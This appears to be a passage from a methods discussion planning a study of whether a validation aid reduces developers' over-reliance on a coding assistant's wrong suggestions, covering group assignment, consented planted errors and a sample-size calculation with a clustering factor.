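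When studying a validation aid, it would be safer to vary who gets the aid than to switch it on and off between tasks. Half of the developers would use it in their usual editor for several weeks, and the other half would use the same coding assistant without it. If the aid were switched between tasks, a developer who had learned from its display of live values to try inputs with tied counts might keep doing so when the display was off, which would hide part of the benefit.

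The hardest part would be finding out which decisions were right. Production failures reveal some of the wrong suggestions that people accepted, but not the correct ones they rejected. The researchers would therefore have to save every suggestion and have experts assess a random sample of accepted and rejected ones, without telling the experts who had the aid. The researchers would also have to follow accepted code for several months, because silent defects can take that long to cause trouble.

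Experts couldn't assess every suggestion, so the editor could also plant a few errors, as Clover does. Developers would agree to this in advance, and the editor would remove any planted error before the code reached the shared program. The errors should resemble those the current model makes in that project.

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50%. The formula above gives 385 wrong suggestions per group if all decisions are independent. Decisions by the same developer tend to be alike, however, and this raises the number by a factor of

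1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of wrong suggestions per developer and r is the correlation between one developer's decisions. With m = 6 and r = 0.1, the factor is 1.5, so each group needs about 578 wrong suggestions. A hundred developers per group would provide 600. If the editor planted errors in 5% of suggestions, each developer would have to see 120 suggestions, which at six a day takes 20 working days.

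A larger version could plant errors in 2% of suggestions for some developers and 10% for others. If people check less when errors are rare, the 2% group would miss a larger share of the planted errors, and the comparison would show whether the aid makes up for this. The researchers should also record the time of day and all the time people spend on each suggestion, including later repairs, to see whether the benefit fades as people tire and how much time each extra caught error takes in real work.
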